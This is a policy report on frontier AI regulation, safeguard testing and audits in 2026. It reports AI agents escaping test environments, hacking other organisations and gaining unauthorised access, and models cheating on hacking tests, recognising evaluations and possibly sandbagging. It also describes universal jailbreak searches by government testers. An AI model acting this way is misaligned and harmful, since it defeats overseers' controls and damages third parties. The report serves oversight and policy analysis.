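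The power to write rules may matter more in the long run. New York's office can consider requiring further reports, including information after an incident, and can ask companies to send it their frameworks. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Governor Hochul announces* that Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The Act specifically mentions extra reporting and publication, but not technical safeguards, so a company could reasonably argue that a kill switch rule goes beyond what the Act allows.

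The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). A company that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or only $365,000 a year. Like California, New York keeps incident reports out of public records, and its first annual summary isn't due until 2028.

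### Whether the laws reward vague promises

The best argument for this design is that it legally binds companies to their published frameworks without locking today's safeguards into law.

But the more a company promises, the more it risks being fined. Suppose company A promises to withhold a model if outside experts can get it to help with any of 20 dangerous tasks, and company B promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both release models that help with three of the tasks. A has broken its framework and could owe $1 million. B has probably complied, although its model is just as dangerous. A's lawyers might reasonably advise it to make its next framework less specific, like B's.

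The laws offer some protection against this. A company can't leave out an inconvenient subject, and it has to justify a material change in public. Because New York requires detail, its attorney general could also argue that B's framework doesn't comply. That argument would be harder to make in California, and the 30-day rule may let a company weaken a promise on 1 March, release a model the next day and explain the change on 31 March.

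The small penalty gives a large company little reason to keep its promises, but also little reason to make them vaguer. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit under some other law, could cost far more than $1 million.

Companies' conduct since January 2026 provides limited evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to meet their legal duties, which may be a way to prevent the attorney general from enforcing their more ambitious promises. It could also be routine compliance, since a document that has to satisfy several laws needs a different structure from one written for researchers.

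Anthropic weakened its promise on safeguards in its February 2026 revision, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing alone doesn't show that the law contributed to the change.

Putting a promise in a separate document may not protect a company. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary framework could fit that definition. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers a company's statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. No court appears to have ruled on either point.

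In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company disputed (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026)). The watchdog could publish its complaint but couldn't take it to court under the Act. SB 53 appears to have led to no penalties in its first eleven months.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete the tests. Although this was not misuse by a person, it is relevant here because SB 53's reporting rules cover both misuse and incidents like this one.

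According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

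Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how agents had earlier gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed evidence that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

It is surprisingly unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of this to the state. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

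1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

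No public account of the Hugging Face attack describes deaths, injuries or damage approaching $1 billion, so the first three fit poorly. The fourth is more plausible, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and the tests were meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that exploiting a technical flaw isn't deception, or that the incident didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

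So an AI company's agents can spend more than two days inside another company's systems without clearly triggering the main incident reporting rule in the AI company's home state. The gap is at least as serious for misuse. If a criminal gang stole a frontier model's weights, the theft itself would not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. By then, the gang could have copied the weights many times.

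Even a reportable incident might produce little information. The state's form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to cover the cause or what the company has done to prevent a repeat, both of which would be more useful to other developers. Because incident reports are exempt from public records requests, the public has no right to see whether OpenAI filed one.

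### Two lawsuits under older and broader laws

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST is suing under California's computer crime law and wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

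LASST also cites a newer California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but it still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI can argue that it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. LASST says the company already knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The case could therefore depend on what warning signs OpenAI had before Hugging Face contacted it.

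The newer law would help less against a developer whose customer deliberately used a model to attack someone, because the developer could blame the customer without claiming that the AI acted alone. New York's RAISE Act expressly allows large developers to argue that another person was responsible.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading users and the public about its testing, in violation of the state's unfair competition law. The front page of the complaint cites those two laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes.

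One possible reason is that the other laws offer better remedies. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. Under SB 53, the state could seek only a penalty, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would reach the same amount, and a company with many millions of users may have misled far more than 400 people.

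Under SB 53, the state would also have to identify either a promise in OpenAI's framework that covered these tests or a false statement about catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 punishes, but an internal policy isn't necessarily part of a published framework.

The state's investigation also shows how much the reporting rules had missed. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab faces. If so, the case for a broader reporting duty is stronger, because other companies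 may have had many similar incidents. Fifteen states have joined a coalition demanding more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws inconsistent with it. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Both states' laws stand unless the Justice Department wins in court or Congress passes a law that overrides them.

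Supporters of a national standard reasonably complain about duplication. A developer may soon have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within three, and Illinois's own law starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). As a partial solution, California and New York can each already accept compliance with a federal incident reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. But no such rule existed when the law firm Davis Polk compared the two Acts in *New York joins California*.

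A private lawsuit could do more damage than the executive order. SpaceXAI is challenging another California law, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. Legal experts fear that a broad ruling could nullify other transparency laws too, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SB 53 would be an obvious next target because it depends heavily on requiring developers to publish information.

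### Three bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, a power that neither California's nor New York's law gives officials. The bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

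| Proposal | Verification | Sanctions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Government-backed evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Power to block dangerous models, including by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Power to block dangerous models, liability for unintended actions that harm third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

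The FRONTIER Act would let the government test a company's claims, but without binding standards the regulator and the company could easily disagree about what counts as dangerous. The MONITOR Act moves the decision to before release, when the government has the most leverage, which would be especially useful for open-weight models. But approval before release would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which involved a model OpenAI was using only internally.

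The SAFE AI Act fits that incident much better. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs, and Hugging Face could have had a clearer route to compensation. The act's liability rule seems less suited to deliberate misuse, where the model does what an attacker intends. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

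## Independent testing and audits of misuse safeguards

Without a law like the SAFE AI Act, most outsiders who test frontier models before release do so at the developer's invitation. The developer usually decides which version they can access, for how long, and how much to tell them about the safeguards.

### Three questions and the access each one needs

Outsiders can investigate three different questions about misuse, and a good answer to one says little about the others.

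| Question | What the outsider needs | What a reassuring answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the dangerous thing? | A version that doesn't refuse, good tools, plenty of computing power and specialists in the subject | Whether a more determined tester would have got more out of the model |
| Do the safeguards hold? | The finished product, and ideally details of how its safeguards work | Whether attackers with more time or newer methods would get through |
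| Does the company follow its own rules? | Internal documents, test records, logs and staff to interview | Whether the rules are strict enough |

To measure what a model can do, testers have to switch off its safeguards first, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received a version of Astra that answers harmful requests. Irregular, a security firm, tested the model's hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. Its predecessor solved 34.

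These results also depend on the tester's effort. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body set up in 2023, improved one model's instructions and tools, which raised its score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

Some capability tests measure what people can do with a model's help. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for a virus experiment. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have. A feasible plan is still some way from a successful experiment, but the institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

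Testing models with safeguards switched off is risky. In July 2026, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's hacking tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It has since tightened security, but developers now have more reason to be careful about whom they trust with a model whose safeguards are off.

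Outsiders can test open-weight models with less help from the developer. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But nobody outside a company can answer the third question without the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand documents.

### How long safeguards hold against government testers

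When UK AISI tests safeguards, its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests. The method counts only if it reliably gets forbidden answers and those answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The testers record how many hours of expert work the search took. They focus on universal jailbreaks because someone building a weapon would need help with many steps.

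By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but the effort required had grown. It compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier system took ten minutes with a method that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method.

That is about 40 times as much work, but the time measured is for finding a jailbreak, not using one. If the person who finds it posts it online, the next attacker may need only a few minutes. The seven hours therefore give the most protection when the company is watching for the attempt and can fix the weakness quickly.

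Protection also varied widely by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that UK AISI needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most, which is encouraging because a company can choose to do more.

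Later results point in both directions:

| Date | Who tested what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Red-teamers attacked Anthropic's newer defences | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours |
| February 2026 | UK AISI tried an automated method on the best-defended systems | The method generated universal jailbreaks |
| Spring 2026 | UK AISI attacked the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak in six hours |
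| September 2026 | Four private firms attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The January figure comes from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), which notes that the testers did find narrower jailbreaks. The February method appears in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, and The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 result. The table suggests that a long run without a success can end as soon as somebody invents a better attack. It doesn't show a steady trend, since the tests covered different companies and subjects and the testers had different skills.

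The Astra result also depends on what counted as a success. A jailbreak had to get the model to do something OpenAI's policies forbid, without making the model much worse at the task. The four firms found no jailbreaks that met this standard. OpenAI's own automated searches, however, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company says it addressed these jailbreaks. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. The outside firms saw more than a customer would, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, but apparently less than OpenAI's team.

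A test of safeguards should also count the honest requests they block. SecureBio did this for biology:

| | Previous model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 171 would get through instead of 338, but out of 1,000 harmless ones, 47 would be wrongly blocked instead of 10. That is probably a good trade for dangerous biology, but a headline about better refusals would leave out the increase in wrongly blocked requests. SecureBio also cautioned, in its earlier test of the previous model, that the answers that get through vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

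### What companies fixed

The clearest benefit of these tests is that companies fixed what the testers found. From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, meeting with OpenAI staff about once a week. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its filters, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It then let the institute test the safeguards again.

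OpenAI let the testers see unreleased safeguards, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, none of which a criminal would have. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. Towards the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings before it found a universal attack. An ordinary attacker who triggered that many warnings would probably lose the account, so in this respect the tests were harder on the safeguards than a real attack would be.

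In July 2025, CAISI staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. They first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but later built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI versions of its models with different levels of protection, along with the scores its filters assigned to each message. One jailbreak they found led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A redesign is much more useful than blocking a single attack if it also stops related ones.

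Most of these details come from the companies, which had reason to choose flattering examples. NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, confirmed that they had made concrete improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts. The best check on a repair is to have the same testers attack it again, which doesn't always happen. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

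### Government testing before release in the United States

Since 2024, US government testers have examined some models before release under voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI intended to make this testing more systematic. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the tests used to make that decision may be classified.

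Ten days later, the government used its existing powers to restrict two AI models without a testing system. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security teams. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

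Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. The company tested several weaker models, including a competitor's model that anyone could download, and found they could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more ordinary programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

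If Anthropic is right, the government took a product away from all its users over a jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing new. But officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting one. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first point. A scale written by the companies could make their own failures look small, so it would be better for testers such as CAISI to do the scoring.

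On 4 August, the White House presented a voluntary framework to leading AI companies, which agreed to it. Under it, developers can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reports that officials from several agencies will review the model and that the company's staff may have limited access to it during that time. This could reduce the risk from unreleased models that companies use internally, a risk many earlier proposals ignored.

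The administration has not published the framework. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. The public doesn't know which "trusted partners" will get early access to the most powerful models.

Smaller developers and those that publish their weights have particular reason to complain. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review but fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Start-ups also can't plan for a 30-day review without knowing what would trigger one.

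The government has a good argument for keeping some of this secret. If it published its test questions, companies could train their models on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might give attackers ideas. But it could publish the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review and the grounds for an objection without causing either problem.

Critics who usually disagree about regulation dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objects that the public can't see the rules meant to protect it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

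A voluntary system also lets a company choose its examiner. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the decision caused concern in the British government. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 report, so its loss of access matters even if American officials keep theirs.

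OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed stronger federal testing, but they disagree about what should happen when a model fails. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI's June proposal would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release but would not let CAISI block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would have little influence. Anthropic proposed a system more like aviation safety regulation, in which the government could stop or reverse a release.

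### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can also examine a company's own argument that its models are safe. The best documented examples from 2026 are reviews of Anthropic by METR, the research organisation that compared companies' safety frameworks. These reviews concern AI that speeds up research or sabotages its developer's work, not misuse, but a review of safeguards against using AI for weapons or hacking would face many of the same problems.

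In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR read the report and non-public material, including a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

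Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the public couldn't check much of the argument, because it relied on internal tests and monitoring and on a survey of how staff used the model.

METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and METR had previously found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the report did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

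Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports since the model's release that it had automated a major field of research. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

A simple pass or fail would have hidden this distinction, because a pass would have suggested that Anthropic's method was sound and a fail that the model was dangerous. METR's criticism had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic discussed partial acceleration directly. It said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

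Redactions mattered more in a March review, in which METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR read an unredacted version and commented on what Anthropic planned to remove for the public. It thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but found several weak steps in the reasoning. Its main disagreement was about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough to have caught a problem.

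In a pilot study in February and March 2026, METR also tried starting from its own questions instead of a company's argument. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful from any auditor because readers can't judge the redacted passages themselves.

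A similar review of misuse safeguards could reveal failures that a jailbreak test would miss. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A filter that works perfectly but doesn't run on some of the traffic may do very well in a laboratory test, but an auditor with the company's logs is more likely to find the gap.

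### How much assurance an audit gives

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of outside testing to permanent access to a company's records. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers could tell such audits apart. At Level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers do now. Levels 2 and 3 give auditors more access and let them rely less on what the company tells them. At Level 4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Level 4 is meant to be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

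The lower levels are easier to reach but rely on the company being fairly honest. At Level 1, a developer could give testers a better-protected version of its model than the one it sells. Auditors could prevent this by confirming that the tested and public versions are the same, and by repeating some tests through ordinary customer accounts. Level 4 would require much more, including tools that let auditors inspect a company's computers without exposing model weights or customers' conversations.

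An auditor also needs a standard to check against. OpenAI's June proposal included a yearly independent audit, but Khan points out that the auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. A company with weak rules could pass, as it could with ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

Few organisations are qualified to audit misuse safeguards. An auditor needs people who understand AI, hacking and biological weapons, and has to keep a model's weights and test results secure. Most people with those skills work for governments, AI companies or firms that sell services to AI companies. The four firms that tested Astra had long relationships with OpenAI. They knew its safeguards well, which probably made them better testers, but they also had reason to hope for more work from the company.

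Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. This might be quicker than building a private assessment industry, and no assessor would fear losing a client. But the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and an administration could be lenient with companies it favours or harsh with those it dislikes.

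Khan also notes that nobody has settled who would pay for audits. If each developer pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. A start-up might struggle to afford an audit just as its first powerful model was ready to sell. A levy on all frontier developers, based on their revenue, would help with both problems.

Financial auditors have long faced this conflict. When the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor had been earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors have to hire and supervise them. An audit firm can't sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to a company it audits, and the partner in charge of the audit has to be replaced after five years. The Act also created a public board to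 inspect audit firms.

Most of these rules could apply to AI, but the small number of developers would weaken them. An accounting firm with 200 similar clients loses 0.5% of its income if one leaves, while an AI auditor with five would lose 20%. Rotating auditors is also difficult if only two or three firms can do the work. The auditors promised for December 2026 under the White House accord would face the same pressures.

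Experts supported outside scrutiny before most of these arrangements existed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 possible measures and four kinds of risk, including biological and other weapons. The ranges below show the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
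|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Third-party audit of the model before release | 62–87% |

At least 97% of the experts considered each of these measures technically feasible. But the survey asked them to assume that the law required the measures, companies carried them out well and competent regulators supervised them, which are the hardest conditions to meet. Only 7.9% of the experts came from industry, so the results are also limited evidence of whether the companies that would have to give outsiders access agreed.

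### Models that recognise a test

Even more independent auditors face the problem that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised an evaluation in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, according to Forkast. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what it can conclude from its alignment tests.

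A model's ability to recognise a test affects the three questions differently. A model might hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has shown that models can do this when told to, but as of December 2025 it had not seen one do it spontaneously during testing. A model might also refuse a harmful request because it recognises a tester, then answer the same request from a customer. Test recognition doesn't affect a separate filter in the same way, and it hardly affects an audit of a company's records.

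Suppose a model gives harmful help in 20 of 1,000 tests, a rate of 2%. If it recognised 411 of them as tests and behaved well in all of those, the 20 failures came from the other 589, a rate of 3.4%. That would be the better estimate for ordinary use. If the model recognised nearly every test, a perfect score would be little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. But a successful jailbreak, whether or not the model knew it was being tested, proves that the safeguards can fail.

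Models can also exploit clues in a test without hiding anything. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because early versions of Astra had inferred from a software variable's name that only one answer could be right. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Such behavior can make a model look more capable than it is, which is the opposite of sandbagging's effect.

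Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, read a sample of what the model did and compare the results with real use. They can also check a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. UK AISI found that this worked well on small models but less well on a larger model doing a complex task. Disguising a test is also difficult. When UK AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite the institute's initial attempts to prevent this.

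## The White House accord and the Paris Call of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised President Trump that they would have outsiders check their safety controls. On 9 November, a mostly different group of companies signed a declaration in Paris with several governments, and only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

### What the six companies promised

The White House agreement is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

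Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the wording.

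| Layer | What the company promised | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they don't hack other systems | What to look for, and how much risk is too much |
| Internal check | To empower a team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | How large the team is, and whether it can stop a release |
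| External check | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire, and what they may see |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive reports from all of these people and see that problems get fixed | How much detail the directors receive, and how often |

The 2023 commitments were more specific than the accord about what companies should do, such as watermarking images and offering bounties for flaws, but nobody had the job of checking. The accord provides for three layers of checking but specifies very little about what the first layer should contain.

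The accord also covers only part of AI misuse. Its list of areas to monitor includes weapons and cyberattacks but not fraud or sexual imagery. Even for weapons, the companies promised to monitor the model's abilities, and the accord doesn't mention safeguards that apply to customers, such as account checks or filters on requests. The clause on hacking concerns malfunctions. Mascellino connects it to a series of incidents at three of the signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment.

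### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the White House published five, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
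| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have a committee of independent directors review compliance, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

As of 6 December, none of these dates had arrived, and no company appears to have announced an auditor hired under the accord. Some companies could argue that they already comply with parts of it. Anthropic, for example, has a third party check about once a year whether it has followed the main procedures in its safety policy, and OpenAI has a board committee that oversees release decisions.

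The dates are in an odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. If it finishes the standards on 31 January and its directors meet the same day, they will be reviewing compliance with rules finished only hours earlier. This may be how a new system has to start, since an auditor must be hired before it can help design the work. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet all five dates without anyone having examined any of its controls.

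The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce. Outsiders will have to learn from the companies or the White House whether the rest happened, although a company could easily name its auditor.

### What an auditor would check

The accord has no equivalent of the licence an accountant needs to audit a company's finances, the published accounting rules the accountant applies, or the signed opinion that shareholders can read.

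The September text doesn't define "independent" or specify what an auditor needs to know. The four firms that tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards for OpenAI might qualify, and so might a large accounting firm with no experience of biological weapons. The text also accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor. Evaluators usually test a model, while auditors usually examine records, so a company that hired only an auditor would learn little about its model, and one that hired only an evaluator would learn little about its records.

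The criteria are the bigger problem. Under the second and third layers, the test is whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The December deadlines don't change this, because the minimum standards are internal, so six companies can have six different minimums, and the differences could be large. By METR's count, Nvidia's safety framework had no capability thresholds, which would leave its auditor with much less to check than OpenAI's auditor.

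An audit like this can still find serious failures. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers had an eleven-month gap that nobody had noticed. The company had intended them to run, so an auditor with access to the logs could have reported the problem under the accord's test. But the auditor would have had no grounds to object if Anthropic had decided in advance to leave the affected traffic unfiltered.

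Auditors report to a committee of the board, and none of the four layers requires a public summary. Some secrecy is reasonable, but a company could publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the overall conclusion and the number of serious problems still unresolved without helping anyone get around a filter.

The accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks its word, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A false claim to have passed an audit might well count as such deception. In California,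 it could also break SB 53 if it concerned catastrophic risk.

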